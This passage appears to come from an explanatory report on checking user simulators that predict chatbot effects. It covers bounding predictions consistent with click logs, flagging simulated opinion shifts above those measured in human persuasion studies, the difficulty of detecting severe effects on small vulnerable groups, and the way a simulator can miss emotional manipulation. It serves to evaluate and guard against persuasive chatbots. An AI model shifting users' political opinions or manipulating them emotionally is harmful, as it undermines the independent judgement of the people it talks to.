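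Developers can't list every model that fits a log, but they could search for the extremes by training two simulators. One would fit the log while predicting as many clicks as possible under the new policy, and the other would fit it while predicting as few as possible. If both fit well, the range of predictions consistent with the log is at least as wide as the gap between theirs. Training the same simulator several times with different random settings is a poor way to estimate this range, because all the copies share the same design.

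The range for beliefs is usually much wider than the range for clicks. If the log doesn't include measurements of belief, it may be compatible with any change in belief that the scale allows, so nearly all the narrowing has to come from experiments with people.

### Flagging effects larger than any measured in people

Developers can also flag any simulated effect larger than the largest one measured in people under similar conditions. Suppose a simulator predicts that one conversation with a new chatbot will move political opinions by an average of 40 points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average of 9.4 points and estimated a maximum of 15.9, so developers should flag this prediction.

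Population averages and individual changes need separate comparisons. An average shift of 40 points across a simulated population is far outside the evidence, but a 40-point shift in a single simulated user is not, since nearly half the people in the analysis by Moore and colleagues moved 44 points on average. Comparisons should also account for starting opinions. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial position in that study, so a simulation of the study should be compared with the effects on people who initially disagreed, which averaged 15.2 points and had an estimated maximum of 26.5.

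A limit like this could hide real susceptibility, because the largest measured effect depends on what researchers were allowed to do and to whom. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people. Their participants watched for about 23 minutes on average, compared with a median of 101 seconds in the comparable experiments they reviewed from the past decade of one major journal.

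A severe effect on a small group would also be hard to find. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 50 points and has no effect on the rest, so the average effect is one point. If changes in opinion otherwise have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that average. The four experiments by Liu and colleagues had 8,883 participants in total, which the researchers believe is close to the most anyone can recruit for such long studies.

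Developers who reduce every simulated effect to the measured maximum could erase a real danger. They should report the simulated number unchanged beside the measured maximum, along with the differences between the two situations. If the simulated users talked to the chatbot every day for a year, a maximum from nine-minute conversations is hardly a limit. If both the simulated and the real users had one short conversation, a simulated effect above the maximum is more likely to be an artifact. If the possible harm is serious, a flagged effect may still justify delaying a launch until better evidence is available.

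The check can reveal manipulation but can't rule it out, because a simulator that ignores emotional appeals will never trigger a warning about them, however strongly they affect people.
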